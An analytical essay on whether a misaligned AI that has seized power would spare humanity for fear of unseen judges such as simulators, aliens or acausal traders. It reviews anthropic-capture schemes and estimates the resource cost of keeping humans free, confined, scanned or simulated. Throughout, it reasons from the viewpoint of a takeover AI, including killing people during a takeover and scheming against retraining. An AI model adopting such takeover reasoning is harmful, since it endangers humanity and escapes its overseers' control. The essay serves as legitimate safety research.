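# What an AI wary of hidden judges would preserve of humanity

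## Why an AI in control might act for judges it cannot see

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its makers did not intend. People who worry about very capable misaligned systems often discuss a takeover, in which such systems seize effectively all power on Earth, and some of them expect few or no humans to survive. An AI could cause these deaths without hating anyone. Humans occupy a planet full of matter it could use, and if left alone they might build a second AI to compete with it.

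Since 2007 a few writers have argued that the AI might still spare humans, even if it felt no kindness towards them, because it might suspect that somebody is judging it. Here, a hidden judge is any being that the AI cannot observe, or has not yet met, and that might reward or penalise it for how it treats humans.

The standard toy case is an AI that wants the universe to hold as many paperclips as possible. It has taken control, so nobody on Earth can stop it, and it places no value on the people around it. But it thinks there is some chance that a hidden judge will give it a great deal of matter to turn into paperclips if those people come through unharmed, or if something of them does. What is the least it must preserve to have that chance?

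The AI could keep humans in four forms. Under free survival, people go on living on Earth and running their own affairs, and the AI intervenes only when someone starts to build a rival AI or a weapon that could kill everyone. Under confined survival, living people inhabit a shelter, habitat or reserve where the AI controls the doors and the food supply. A stored brain scan is an archived file that records one person's brain in enough detail to restart the mind, but the mind is not running. Simulated humans are minds running on a computer that live and work in a simulated town, whether the AI copied them from real people (such copies are called uploads) or made them from scratch.

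### Three ways a judge could matter

The AI may be living in a simulation. The world it has conquered would then be a computation on hardware belonging to someone else, the simulator, who could stop the program at any moment and reward or punish the AI for what it did. Suppose the simulator wants to know how newly built AIs treat the species that made them. It lets the takeover happen and watches for a simulated year. If the simulated humans are still alive and well, it gives the AI some matter in base reality, the physical world outside any simulation.

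The AI may also meet aliens after spreading outward from Earth for a very long time. They might ask what became of humanity and offer a star in exchange for whatever is left of it. In this case the AI knows it is in base reality, but at the moment of takeover it cannot tell who it will meet or what they will want to buy.

The last and strangest route is what writers on decision theory call acausal trade, an exchange between parties who cannot communicate, each acting on its prediction of the other. A civilisation might be so distant that no signal will ever pass between it and Earth, yet still want species such as ours to survive. From its general knowledge of how AIs come about, it can work out what an AI in this position is likely to do. It makes paperclips in its own territory only if it predicts that such AIs spare their makers. The AI works out that civilisations of this sort probably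 exist, and acts on its prediction of what they will do.

All three routes appear in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, a 2024 draft by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His "cosmic host" is whatever being or set of beings has the preferences that dominate at the largest scale. He gives several separate reasons for thinking one probably exists: we may live in a simulation, the universe may be infinite or at least big enough to contain many advanced civilisations, and there may be other universes. He also observes that a simulator with complete access to a world might not interfere in it if the simulation's purpose requires that, so seeing no interference gives the AI little evidence either way. It is less clear how much anyone can infer about what such beings want. *What can we say about the cosmic host*, a 2026 reply, argues that the picture rests on assumptions about the motives of advanced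 AIs and aliens, and about their thinking converging, that need better grounding.

### From Nelson's promise to Soares's critique

The simulation route has the longest history. It begins with Bostrom's simulation argument, which is roughly that if advanced civilisations run many simulated histories, most beings with experiences like ours are inside one. People who meet this argument tend to find it interesting and then carry on as before. In a series of blog posts that includes *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), Rolf Nelson asked whether an AI would do the same. He admitted that neither he nor his readers would change their behaviour because of the argument. But an AI might dismiss it for different reasons, or might not dismiss it at all.

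Nelson had already put a scheme to SL4, a mailing list about the far future of technology. He asked its readers to imagine two versions of the year 2040. In one, people build a friendly AI. In the other, they accidentally release a rogue AI whose only goal is to compute some quantity C to 400 decimal places, and it is about to convert the whole Earth into computing hardware to do so. Nelson proposed deterring the rogue AI with a public promise made in 2007. If the friendly AI is built, he will ask it to create a copy of the rogue one, give the copy the beliefs and observations the rogue would have had, and run it until it believes it is about to destroy humankind. If the copy goes ahead, he will shut it down before it finishes computing C. If it relents and rewrites itself to be friendly, he will let it complete the calculation. The rogue AI of 2040 has absorbed the Internet, so it knows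 about the promise, and it has no reliable way to tell whether it is the original or the copy.

On his blog, Nelson gave a version of this with numbers. Alice and Bob each offer to build a friendly AI. One would succeed and the other would build a ruthless reward-seeker by mistake, but nobody can tell in advance which. They announce that a coin will decide who builds, and that if the competent one wins, the friendly AI will create the ruthless one inside a simulated world and shut it off unless it behaves. The ruthless AI therefore exists whoever wins, and it receives the same inputs either way. If it crushes everybody, it gets full reward (1 on Nelson's scale) in base reality and nothing in the simulation. It could instead choose what Nelson called the "Grudgingly Friendly Outcome", in which it keeps control and guards its reward, but gives the citizens reasonable autonomy wherever it can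 do so without substantial risk to itself. That is worth 0.999 to it in both cases. Because grudging friendliness gives up so little reward, it is the better choice if the AI thinks the chance that it is in the simulation is even slightly more than one in a thousand.

Nelson listed ways the scheme could fail. The AI might destroy the world before it thought about simulations, its builders might program in, as an axiom, that its world is real, or it might have a goal of never letting anyone manipulate it. He also noticed that the philosopher Adam Elga had described a similar idea in 2004, using a human villain, Dr. Evil, who learns that somebody has made a duplicate of him and will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. Elga concluded that a rational Dr. Evil should let himself be deterred, though he was not entirely comfortable with that conclusion.

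Bostrom named the idea "anthropic capture" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and the name is now the usual one. It describes an AI that thinks it may be in a simulation and so tries to behave in ways the simulators would reward. According to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 13*, the idea has its own boxed section in the chapter on limiting what an AI can do, which also covers sealing the AI off from the world and fitting it with tripwires.

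Three years later, Turchin (2017) turned the idea into a letter to a young AI, *Message to Any Future AI*. It assumes that the AI will one day read the Internet, and gives around forty arguments for keeping humans alive. Some concern simulations nested to an unknown depth, with somebody testing the AI's benevolence, and the full text has a section on "Rolf Nelson's attack". Others propose a general bargain among humans, AIs, aliens and the owners of simulations. A reader objected that an AI should discount all these arguments because their author obviously wants to live. Turchin answered that if somebody offers ten paperclips in exchange for his life, his wish to live is evidence that he will keep his side of the deal. That is a decent defense of the arguments that make offers, but a weaker one of the rest, where a motivated author is a less reliable guide.

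Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned that AI could kill everyone, criticized this whole family of ideas in 2022. He argued that people with present-day computers will not build a simulation that fools a superintelligence, and that they cannot get half the universe from an AI by offering it less than half in return. If they plan to create copies of the AI and make things go badly for the ones that refuse, he said, they are making a threat, which a sensible agent ignores because agents that give in to threats attract more of them. That last objection applies directly to Nelson's unplugged copy. Soares also questioned why, even if the AI is to some degree in a simulation, the simulators should be expected to reward kindness to humans rather than anything else.

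### Matolcsi's version

The fullest reply, David Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), changes the scheme at each point Soares had criticised. The simulators are now the descendants of some civilisation like ours, rather than us. That civilisation built an aligned AI and went on to settle a large part of the universe. With those resources, they simulate many societies on the verge of building advanced AI, well enough that an AI just capable of taking over its world cannot tell the simulation from reality. In each simulation where a misaligned AI takes over, they watch what it does next.

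The judges want the AI to prevent anyone from building another dangerous AI and otherwise leave people unharmed. Before it becomes clever enough to find out whether it is in a test, it should also alter its own code so that it and its successors will let humans live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. An AI that complies gets more planets in the real universe than the one it gave up (ten, for illustration). An AI that refuses has to stop what it is doing and at best gets a server to run on. Matolcsi insists that nobody tortures it, partly on moral grounds and partly so that the offer does not count as a threat.

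Now consider an AI that has taken over in base reality. It sees exactly what the simulated ones see. Matolcsi leaves his argument in words, but the arithmetic is short and worth doing. Let $p$ be the share of civilisations like ours that succeed, and let each of those run $N$ simulated takeovers and pay $r$ to every AI that behaves. The remaining share, $1-p$, produce one real takeover each, and sparing humans there costs the AI $c$. If the AI considers itself equally likely to be any of these, the probability that it is in a simulation is

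$$q = \frac{pN}{pN + (1-p)}$$

With one civilisation in ten succeeding and a thousand simulations apiece, that comes to about 99%. Sparing the humans pays when $q\,r > (1-q)\,c$, which simplifies to

$$p\,N\,r > (1-p)\,c$$

(This assumes that the AI values resources in proportion to their amount and gives no value to simulated ones. Counting cases in this way also gets murky if the universe is infinite, as Matolcsi acknowledges.)

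The number of simulations and the reward per simulation matter in the last line only through their product. A million simulations that each offer ten planets are worth the same to this AI as a single one that offers ten million. This answers an objection that one reader raised under Matolcsi's post, and that Nelson had anticipated in 2007, that the victorious AI could run simulations too. It could fill the universe with simulations of its own early period that use few resources and in which nobody rewards kindness, so that any AI at that stage would conclude it was probably in one of them. But simulated copies whose treatment does not depend on how they behave add nothing to either side of the inequality. To shift it, the AI would have to reward its copies for being ruthless, and reward them more than the humans' descendants were offering for mercy.

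The product also explains why the scheme amounts to acausal trade, as Matolcsi accepts. If only the total compensation counts, the successful civilisation could predict the AI's conduct by simulation or any other method and compensate it accordingly. Soares, in the comments, went further and held that the simulations add nothing. Matolcsi wants to keep them because the first AI to take over may not be an ideal reasoner. It might disregard an abstract bargain with a distant civilisation but still take notice if it thought it was probably in a simulation.

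In response to the complaint that simulators might want anything, Matolcsi argues that an AI wondering who would simulate Earth at this moment in its history will think first of Earth's own descendants. Those still on humanity's side have at least as good a reason to run such simulations as anybody else. This is plausible but not compelling, and he lists the many other possible simulators among the ways his hope could fail. The descendants also might not follow through. He wrote the post partly so that an AI would find it and take it as evidence that people like him intend to reward such an AI. One commenter compared this to a child who vows to spend all his adult money on comic books and action figures. Matolcsi replied that a child who solemnly promised a hundred-millionth of his adult fortune would probably keep his word.

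Soares conceded several points after a private exchange with Matolcsi, though he still doubted that humanity's friends could outbid everyone else who wants something from the AI. He also suggested a simpler trade, in which the simulators introduce themselves as aliens, buy the humans for one star and add a second, rather than hide and then give two stars to an AI that gave up one. He said this would achieve the same result, provided AIs can foresee such buyers and therefore save copies of their makers.

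Replacing a person living on Earth with a copy of their mind may well make no difference to the AI's accounts, but it does to the humans. Matolcsi's proposal asks for free survival and treats uploads in a virtual world as a much worse alternative. In the comments, Soares writes in one place about paying for a "human reserve" and in another about aliens who buy brain-states. In all four outcomes the AI does what a hidden judge wants, but the outcomes are quite different for the people involved.

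An AI might ignore hidden judges altogether, for one of Nelson's reasons or a better one. But suppose it gives them enough weight to accept a small loss for their sake. It will still want to keep that loss as small as it can, so the form in which it keeps humans will depend first on how much it must give up for each form, and then on which forms the judges would reward.

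## What each form of human survival would cost the AI

Most people who have estimated this think an AI would need only a tiny share of its resources to keep humans alive. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, guessed that preserving the Earth would take less than a billionth of the matter and energy an AI could ever reach by expanding from Earth. He thought that keeping people alive in a shelter while industry ruins the planet would take less, and that keeping them only as uploads might use about a trillionth. Greenblatt called these low-effort notes on a very speculative topic, but the alignment researcher Paul Christiano had made a similar guess in a comment on Nate Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), that an AI would gain between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion by killing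 humans.

Neither of them shows much working, but we can reconstruct most of it. The AI gives up some matter, sunlight and time to keep humans in any form. If it is patient and has no rivals, nearly all of what it gives up is time.

### Matter, including eight billion brain scans

In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) calculated that a civilisation starting from Earth could affect at most about 20 billion galaxies, which contain between $10^{21}$ and $10^{23}$ stars. The Earth's mass is a few millionths of the Sun's. If the AI gave humans the Sun and all its planets permanently, it would lose no more than one part in $10^{21}$ of those stars. Greenblatt therefore treats giving humans an entire star, a few decades after takeover, as a negligible loss, provided the AI has no special preference for resources near Earth.

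Stored brain scans need less matter still, though an archive of everyone alive would be a large object by human standards. The best published figure for data per brain comes from a very small piece of one. Shapson-Coe and colleagues (2024), in *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution*, imaged about a cubic millimetre of human cortex with an electron microscope, and the data filled 1.4 petabytes ($1.4 \times 10^{15}$ bytes). A whole brain has a volume of roughly 1.3 million cubic millimetres, so at the same resolution

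$$1.4 \times 10^{15} \times 1.3 \times 10^{6} \approx 1.8 \times 10^{21} \text{ bytes per brain}$$

$$1.8 \times 10^{21} \times 8 \times 10^{9} \approx 1.5 \times 10^{31} \text{ bytes for everyone}$$

A present-day hard drive holds about 30 terabytes and weighs about 0.7 kilograms. The archive would fill $5 \times 10^{17}$ of them, with a total mass of about $3.4 \times 10^{17}$ kilograms, or a millionth of the mass of Mercury.

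A lot of that data is probably unnecessary. The sample contained about 150 million synapses, the connections between neurons. If the rest of the brain were equally dense, it would have about $2 \times 10^{14}$ of them, and ten bytes for each would be enough to record which neuron it leads to and roughly how strong it is. That shrinks a brain to two petabytes and the whole archive by a factor of nearly a million. Whether a mind could restart from so spare a record is an open question, but the AI has more than enough resources to keep the longer version. Ord puts the total mass-energy of the affectable universe at around $10^{53}$ kilograms. About $6 \times 10^{50}$ kilograms remain after subtracting the dark energy, the dark matter and the thin gas between galaxies, none of which anyone knows how to use. Hard drives holding the full archive would take up less than one part in $10^{33}$ of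 that mass.

### Why time costs more

Greenblatt's trillionth is far larger than that figure because of what the AI would do if it had no humans to keep. It would have just won control of a planet with mines, power stations and factories, and would build machines that build more machines, and eventually probes to send to other galaxies. The fastest way to do this would probably make the Earth uninhabitable.

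An AI that wants people to survive outdoors has to limit its industry on Earth, partly because of waste heat. Dawn Drescher (2026), in *Welfare Biology and AI*, calculates that waste heat equal to 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs would raise its temperature by about 0.7 degrees. That is roughly a hundred times the energy humanity uses now. An industry that began at today's level and kept doubling would get there in six or seven doublings. After six or seven more, its waste heat would equal the absorbed sunlight and warm the planet by something like fifty degrees. The AI would have to stop well before this and continue its growth on the Moon, on Mercury or in orbit. If it is content to keep people indoors, it has to build the shelters and move everyone in before it carries on. Christiano considers this kind of damage to the climate a much more plausible cause of death than an AI that blocks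 out the Sun. A reader commenting on the essay *On eating the sun* also says that what the AI would really give up is the chance to bulldoze the Earth into an efficient factory at once.

A delay on Earth costs the AI distant galaxies. The expansion of space is speeding up, so there is a limit to how far anything leaving Earth today can ever travel, even at the speed of light. Ord puts this limit at 16.5 billion light years, on a scale that factors out the expansion, and it shrinks by about one light year every year. The volume of a sphere shrinks three times as fast, proportionally, as its radius:

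$$\frac{3\,\Delta r}{r} = \frac{3 \times 1}{16.5 \times 10^{9}} \approx 1.8 \times 10^{-10} \text{ per year}$$

This rounds to Ord's "one part in 5 billion". With his estimate of 17.5 billion galaxies (which he rounds up to 20 billion), it comes to about three galaxies a year. Matolcsi reports both figures correctly. Ord also gives the fraction in his earlier book, *The precipice* (2020). The fraction hardly depends on how fast the AI's probes fly, since slower probes can reach fewer galaxies, but each year of delay puts nearly the same share of them out of reach.

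Ord's rate lets us convert the guesses about resources into guesses about time. A billionth of reachable resources corresponds to a delay of about five and a half years, a trillionth to two days, and $1.5 \times 10^{-11}$ to a month. Christiano expected that keeping Earth livable would slow the AI by something more like a month than a year. On the view he associates with Soares's institute, where AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful almost at once, he thought the delay would be more like hours or days. Greenblatt, answering questions under his own post, estimated a delay of less than three years, and probably less than one, for an AI that leaves the planet intact and does most of its growing in space. For shelters, he thought a year was a safe upper limit and a month more likely. His headline figures therefore agree fairly well with Ord's astronomy.

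Giving humans a star of their own would be a much smaller loss to the AI than these delays. By Ord's count, the AI loses thousands of stars for every second it waits, so one star is equivalent to less than a thousandth of a second of waiting. The stars it could still reach also burn fuel while it waits, but Ord estimates that a star radiates less than 0.1% of its mass as light. That loss would matter little to an AI with a better way of getting energy out of matter, such as dropping it into black holes.

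Greenblatt's post suggests that uploads would cost the AI perhaps a thousandth as much as living people. In the comments, though, he says that the main cost of uploads is the time it takes to round people up and scan them before they die, and that this delay seems comparable to the delay for shelters. I think the comment is closer to the truth, because in both cases the AI has to delay its industry while it gathers eight billion people from across the planet.

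The AI might not have to wait idly while it collects and scans people. Suppose its industry is growing steadily and it diverts 1% of its capacity to this work for a month. Its growth slows by about 1%, which puts it about seven hours behind schedule, and it loses around $1.5 \times 10^{-13}$ of its reachable resources. If it instead has to hold everything back for three weeks, it loses about $10^{-11}$. Greenblatt's trillionth is a reasonable number between the two, but the factor of a thousand could easily disappear. Newly made simulated humans avoid the problem, because the AI can design them whenever it likes without collecting anyone.

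Matolcsi suggests that the AI may lose nothing from the delay, even if it lets humans live freely on Earth. A careful AI would want to be sure its successors will share its goals before it sends probes to places where it might lose control of them, and it might also want to think about simulations and acausal trade first. If this takes several years anyway, the AI can leave people alone and build its factories on Mars in the meantime.

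Aliens could increase the AI's loss from delay, because any civilisations expanding towards us would have more time to claim territory that the AI could otherwise have had. Matolcsi argues that the nearest ones are probably at least 100 million light years away, because if they were more common, one would have taken the Earth already. He concludes that the AI would lose at most one part in a hundred million from a year's delay. He does not show the calculation, but dividing one light year by 100 million gives his figure. If aliens surrounded us at that distance, the loss by volume would be three times as large. His bound is therefore good only to an order of magnitude, and in the worst case the loss from a year's delay could be well over ten times Greenblatt's billionth.

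Ord also assumes the standard cosmological model, in which the expansion of the universe accelerates forever, and he warns that his limits may not apply if that assumption is wrong.

### Sunlight

Some of the public argument has been about sunlight instead. A very capable AI might surround the Sun with a Dyson swarm, a huge number of orbiting collectors that capture most of its output. Drescher describes a design by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg that takes Mercury apart for raw material over 31 years. Because the swarm grows exponentially, Earth's sunlight hardly changes for the first 27 years and then falls to almost nothing in the last few. Earth's surface then freezes within months, although the oceans take centuries to freeze.

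The AI could leave a gap. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded Soares's institute, put the price at $4.5 \times 10^{-10}$ of the AI's income. This is simply the fraction of the Sun's light that hits the Earth:

$$\frac{\pi R^2}{4 \pi d^2} = \frac{(6.4 \times 10^{6})^2}{4\,(1.5 \times 10^{11})^2} \approx 4.5 \times 10^{-10}$$

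where $R$ is the Earth's radius and $d$ its distance from the Sun, both in metres. He compared it to asking Bernard Arnault, who had about $170 billion, for $77.

The gap has to move with the Earth. Drescher points out that collectors would need sensors and engines to get out of the way at the right moment. Plain mirrors can't do this, so an AI that uses them has to leave open a complete band beneath the Earth's orbit. The band is only 0.005 degrees wide, but it takes up about $4 \times 10^{-5}$ of the sphere, roughly 100,000 times as much as the moving gap. In either design the AI also has to maintain the swarm, because dead collectors would gradually drift into the Earth's sunlight.

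Both calculations treat the Sun as a point, which makes the gaps much too small. The Sun is about 109 times as wide as the Earth, and the beam from its whole disc to the Earth is about 860,000 kilometres across at Mercury's orbit. People would see only a tiny spot of the Sun through Yudkowsky's gap at that distance. To show them the whole Sun, a moving gap would have to cover about $1.4 \times 10^{-5}$ of the sphere, and a fixed band about 0.7%. Most of the light coming through would miss the Earth, but the AI could catch it with more collectors farther out. Yudkowsky's number is therefore best read as the minimum energy any design must give up to keep the Earth as bright as it is now.

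These are all fractions of one star's output, while Greenblatt's billionth is a fraction of everything the AI could ever reach, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Lost sunlight matters to that larger total only while the Sun is the AI's main source of power. If the AI needed a year of the Sun's output to launch its probes, losing 0.7% of it would delay the launch by less than three days, and the AI would lose about a trillionth of the resources it could reach. After the launch, even the wasteful design would use less than a hundredth of one star's output.

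People in a habitat could manage on much less. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so Yudkowsky estimates 800 gigawatts for the whole population, or about $2 \times 10^{-15}$ of the Sun's output. That leaves out the inefficiency of growing food, but even if farming wasted 99% of the light, the total would be $2 \times 10^{-13}$. Eight billion running uploads would take $2 \times 10^{-11}$ of the Sun's output at a megawatt each, which is 50,000 times what a human brain uses.

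### Impatience and races

A month's delay sets the AI back so little on Ord's figures because they are for an AI that doesn't mind waiting billions of years for most of its galaxies. If it instead cared 1% less about a paperclip for every year it had to wait, it would lose about 0.08% of everything it values by waiting a month, some fifty million times as much. Greenblatt lists this sort of impatience among the main reasons why a small motive to keep humans might not be enough. He adds that a very impatient AI is less likely to take over, since it has less to gain from a distant future and more reason to accept a deal with humans now.

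Competition has a similar effect on a patient AI. Two AIs of equal strength might each double their industry every month and eventually divide the universe in proportion to their industrial capacity. If one stops for a month to put humans into shelters, it resumes with half its rival's capacity and ends up with a third of the universe instead of half. If it stops for only a day, it loses about 1% of the share it would have had. The two AIs together lose almost nothing, because the rival gains whatever the one that pauses gives up. Both would do better to agree on a pause, if each could trust the other to keep to it.

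Christiano thought that a conflict like this was the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Soares replied that he did not expect drawn-out fights over resources, because he thinks it is easier for a single AI to gain a decisive advantage quickly. If he is right, the low estimates are more plausible, which may weaken his own position. In a real race, stored scans would not be a safe fallback either, because a day spent collecting people would lose the AI the same 1% whether they were sheltered or scanned.

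The AI might also want the Earth in particular. Christiano mentions an AI set on turning this planet into a giant data centre, for which other planets would not be substitutes. Or the AI might never get round to saving anyone. Greenblatt observes that human organisations are bad at carrying out tiny priorities that need few resources but are unrelated to their main work, although he thinks an AI may be better able to do so during a vast industrial expansion. Overall, he estimated a chance of around 20% that an AI would have a small motive to save people and still fail to save them from the industrial expansion.

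### A billionth of the universe is still several galaxies

A reader of Greenblatt's post objected that his fractions obscure how much the AI would give up. Giving up one galaxy in a billion to preserve the Earth still means giving up a whole galaxy, with perhaps a hundred billion stars. The reader compared the AI to a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents. Such a shopper spends his whole fruit budget on peaches instead of setting aside 1% for apples. An AI that slightly likes having humans around will likewise choose the extra galaxy, unless it has some taste for variety or values each additional galaxy less than the last.

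Another reader estimated how much computation living humans displace. He took $10^{35}$ operations per second as a plausible lower bound for what a kilogram of matter could compute, and allowed each person a hundred times their own weight in supplies. He estimated that one second of one human life uses matter that could have done about $10^{39}$ operations, which would take all the computers now in existence some three billion years.

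Greenblatt answered that by caring slightly he had meant that an AI would give up a billionth of its resources for humans however rich it turned out to be. He said that people often behave this way, and that even fairly utilitarian people would probably not kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. Christiano had made a related point about money, noting that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year and that we spend far more than that on preserving the environment or respecting gods we are fairly sure do not exist. A third reader found it bizarre to expect a superintelligence to be so insensitive to scale. Yudkowsky similarly argues that Arnault would spend $77 on something he wanted, but that having $170 billion does not make him want it.

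I think the objection succeeds against the standard paperclip maximiser but is much weaker against AIs in general, whose preferences could be as messy as ours. Greenblatt concedes the first point, saying that an AI that cares only about the final arrangement of matter will not keep humans alive out of kindness, however few resources that would take.

The paperclip maximiser will compare a judge's offer with the number of galaxies it would lose, not the percentage, because it does not act out of kindness. Some of the offers discussed earlier are too small by this measure. The extra star from Soares's aliens would not make up for a thousandth of a second of delay, and Matolcsi's ten planets would make up for even less. Matolcsi recognises the problem and says the simulators should find out how much the AI expects to lose from the delay and promise it significantly more.

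The amounts are large but not absurd. Suppose, as before, that one civilisation in ten succeeds in building an aligned AI, and that a misaligned AI loses a year, or three galaxies, by sparing humans. There are nine failures for each success, so by the inequality in the previous section each successful civilisation has to give up more than 27 galaxies in total. That is about one part in 700 million of the 20 billion or so galaxies it can reach. Matolcsi thinks that enough people alive today care about their friends and families to set aside one part in ten million for this purpose.

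The estimates below are for a patient AI that has already won and has no rivals. The delays are guesses, and the shares are calculated from them using Ord's rate, except where the table gives another source.

| Form of survival | Dominant cost | Estimated share of reachable resources |
|---|---|---|
| Free survival on a preserved Earth | Moving industry into space; probably under a year of delay | Up to about $2 \times 10^{-10}$ (Greenblatt: under $10^{-9}$); around $10^{-8}$ if expanding aliens are close (Matolcsi) |
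| Confined survival | Building shelters and moving people in; probably under a month of delay | Up to about $1.5 \times 10^{-11}$ |
| Simulated humans copied from real people | Collecting and scanning people; hours to weeks of delay | $10^{-13}$ to $10^{-11}$ (Greenblatt: perhaps $10^{-12}$) |
| Stored brain scans | The same collecting and scanning | $10^{-13}$ to $10^{-11}$, of which storage is under $10^{-33}$ |
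| Simulated humans made from scratch | Hardware and power, with no delay | Far below $10^{-21}$ |

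## What each kind of judge would reward

If the AI considered only its own losses, it would keep nobody who is alive today, because it could run a town of newly designed simulated humans with very few resources and call that humanity. It will keep something that takes more resources only if it expects a judge to reward it more for doing so. It has never met any of these judges, so it has to infer what they want from what it knows about how civilisations arise and what their members care about.

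### Simulators descended from humans

The descendants of a civilisation like ours are the easiest judges to predict, because Matolcsi, who hopes to be among them, has described how he would reward an AI if he ran the simulations himself. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, he tells the AI to expect somebody with similar principles, not him in particular.

| What the AI does in the simulation | What Matolcsi would pay |
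|---|---|
| Leaves people alive and free on Earth, and steps in only to stop them destroying themselves | 10 planets |
| Does the same and also makes improvements that people accept | 20 planets |
| Kills some people during the takeover, then leaves the rest free | 10 planets, minus a deduction in proportion to the number killed |
| Leaves only some human population permanently alive and free | 2 planets |
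| Kills everyone but runs their uploads in a virtual world | 2 planets, if the uploads have experiences like those of living people |
| Refuses to cooperate | No planets, and at best a server to run on |

The improvements must be ones he approves of and people on Earth don't really mind. He suggests ending animal suffering by some futuristic method that doesn't bother anyone, or running a pleasant simulated afterlife for people who agree to be uploaded. He would be cautious about this and largely defer to what he and others alive in 2024 would have approved of.

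The number of planets is a placeholder, and the ratios are more informative. Matolcsi would give up five times as many planets for free people as for the same people in a virtual world. He explains this by describing his mind as a parliament. The conservative, common-sense members vote for the deal because they don't want his friends and their children to die. The utilitarian members have no interest in it, because it gives up several planets' worth of good lives in one world to save a single planet in another.

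This implies, though he doesn't say so, that an AI hoping for payment should predict the tastes of the minority who would pay, not those of the average citizen. Descendants who care only about the total number of good lives won't pay AIs to spare the Earth. Those who would pay are likely to be rather old-fashioned about bodies, families and the Earth.

Matolcsi doesn't specify a reward for two of the other forms. Keeping people in a shelter presumably wouldn't earn the AI ten planets, because they wouldn't be living in freedom, but he doesn't say whether it would earn more than uploads do. He also says nothing about scans that nobody runs. These have no experiences, so they fail the condition he places on uploads. A simulator has no use for them either, because he already has a complete record of everyone in the simulation. Bostrom points out that simulators might well be able to continue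 the lives of people who have died in a simulation. Matolcsi offers rewards to influence AIs in base reality, so he wants the simulated AI to behave exactly as he hopes a real one will.

His deduction for deaths leaves a gap. Let $k$ be the fraction of humanity that the AI kills. If Matolcsi subtracts in proportion but never goes below two planets, he pays

$$\max\bigl(2,\ 10(1-k)\bigr)$$

and an AI that has already killed 80% of people loses nothing more by killing nearly all the others. He could fix this by paying $2 + 8(1-k)$, which falls with every death.

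Matolcsi recognises that neither formula would make an AI careful during the takeover itself. He expects that it wouldn't bomb Papua New Guinea for no reason, but would bomb the United States if this brought it closer to winning. Suppose the full reward were four galaxies and the AI were 99% sure that it was in a simulation. Killing 80% of humanity would make it give up about 3.2 galaxies in the simulation. The killing would still increase its expected reward if it raised the AI's chance of winning 20 billion galaxies in base reality by one in sixty million.

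If an AI doesn't want planets and only wants to survive, protect its reward signal or finish one difficult but limited task, Matolcsi would reward it with a chance of survival. He would guarantee survival if the AI builds a successor that is aligned with humanity and hands over power. The successor may include a guardrail that protects the old AI. If the AI keeps power but leaves people safe and free, its chance is 50%. If it harms people unnecessarily, its chance is at most 25%. He can ask these AIs for much more than leaving people safe and free because they lose so little by giving back the universe. To avoid making takeover the best-rewarded choice, he would also revive any AI that could have schemed but chose to let its makers retrain it, and reward it at least as well as one that took over.

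Soares argued that people can't bargain for what they really want, because how to specify it is an unsolved part of alignment. Matolcsi answers that nobody needs to specify it. During training, the AI learned to predict concrete events, such as which action would get an upvote from a human. If it believes that humanity's descendants are watching, it has to predict which action they will reward. That is harder, since it has never had any feedback from them, but he considers it an ordinary prediction problem and not an especially hard one. He is also asking for less than the best possible future, since he only wants the AI to leave people alone, prevent other disasters with as little interference as it can, and let the next generation grow up.

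This is convincing for the broad ranking. An AI that has read most of what people have written will know that they would rather live than be stored as a file. It will find finer distinctions harder, such as whether a large and comfortable reserve would satisfy the judges as well as the open Earth, because people today disagree about them or have never thought about them. The AI could also save the most resources on these distinctions by assuming that the judges would accept less.

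### Aliens who arrive later

Aliens have no particular reason to share these tastes, and unlike a simulator, they can take what they buy with them. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares agreed that an AI could plausibly save people's brain states and sell them to alien trading partners. He also mentioned aliens who would pay the AI to let them put humans in a zoo. He had not tried to work out which was more likely, because he thought it mattered little compared with losing the rest of the universe.

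One reader asked why aliens would be more likely than the AI itself to want a human zoo, and suggested that there may be a great many aliens, so a few could want one even if the average alien doesn't care. The AI can therefore expect a buyer without knowing anything about a particular species. Soares has suggested elsewhere that if humans do build an aligned AI and spread outwards, they might spend some of their resources on buying the stored minds of aliens whose own AIs had killed them. Humans are the one species the AI knows well, so if some of them would do this, some aliens might too.

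These buyers don't need living humans because a good enough scan contains the mind they want. They can restart it on their own hardware, or build it a body if the AI has also kept some human genomes. The AI can also sell the same scan to a second buyer, which it cannot do with a person.

The long wait is another reason to prefer scans. Matolcsi estimates that the nearest expanding aliens are at least 100 million light years away. At the minimum distance, the two sides would need about 50 million years to meet, even if both travelled at almost the speed of light. Our species is around 300,000 years old. To sell living humans, the AI would have to maintain a population for more than 150 times as long as humans have existed, and the aliens would receive remote descendants who might no longer be recognisably human. To keep scans, it would only have to replace the storage as it wore out.

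How many people the AI scans depends on why the aliens want them. Charitable aliens who regret the deaths of eight billion people would presumably reward the AI for each one they could bring back. Alien scientists who want to know what kind of species builds such an AI might be satisfied with a few thousand people and a copy of the Internet. The main drawback of scanning for the AI is the time it takes to gather people, and a small sample would take much less. When it does the scanning, the AI won't know which kind of alien it will meet. If it thinks scientists are much more common than philanthropists, it may not scan most people.

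### Distant traders

A distant civilisation in an acausal trade never receives a scan or a photograph, so it can only have preferences about what happens on Earth. Most such traders would place little value on an archive that nobody opens, unless they expected the AI to sell it to someone who would open it. They have more reason to reward the AI for keeping people alive, whether in bodies or as running uploads.

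It is less obvious why they would care about strangers at all. Christiano appeals to evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). Suppose the universe is so large that many agents elsewhere reason much as the AI does. If the AI gives a little weight to what they value, that is evidence that they are giving a little weight to what it values. A paperclip maximiser might then do small favours for distant civilisations and expect some extra paperclips in places it will never see. This requires only that the agents are similar enough for their choices to be correlated. Unlike in the bargain described earlier, nobody has to predict a specific offer.

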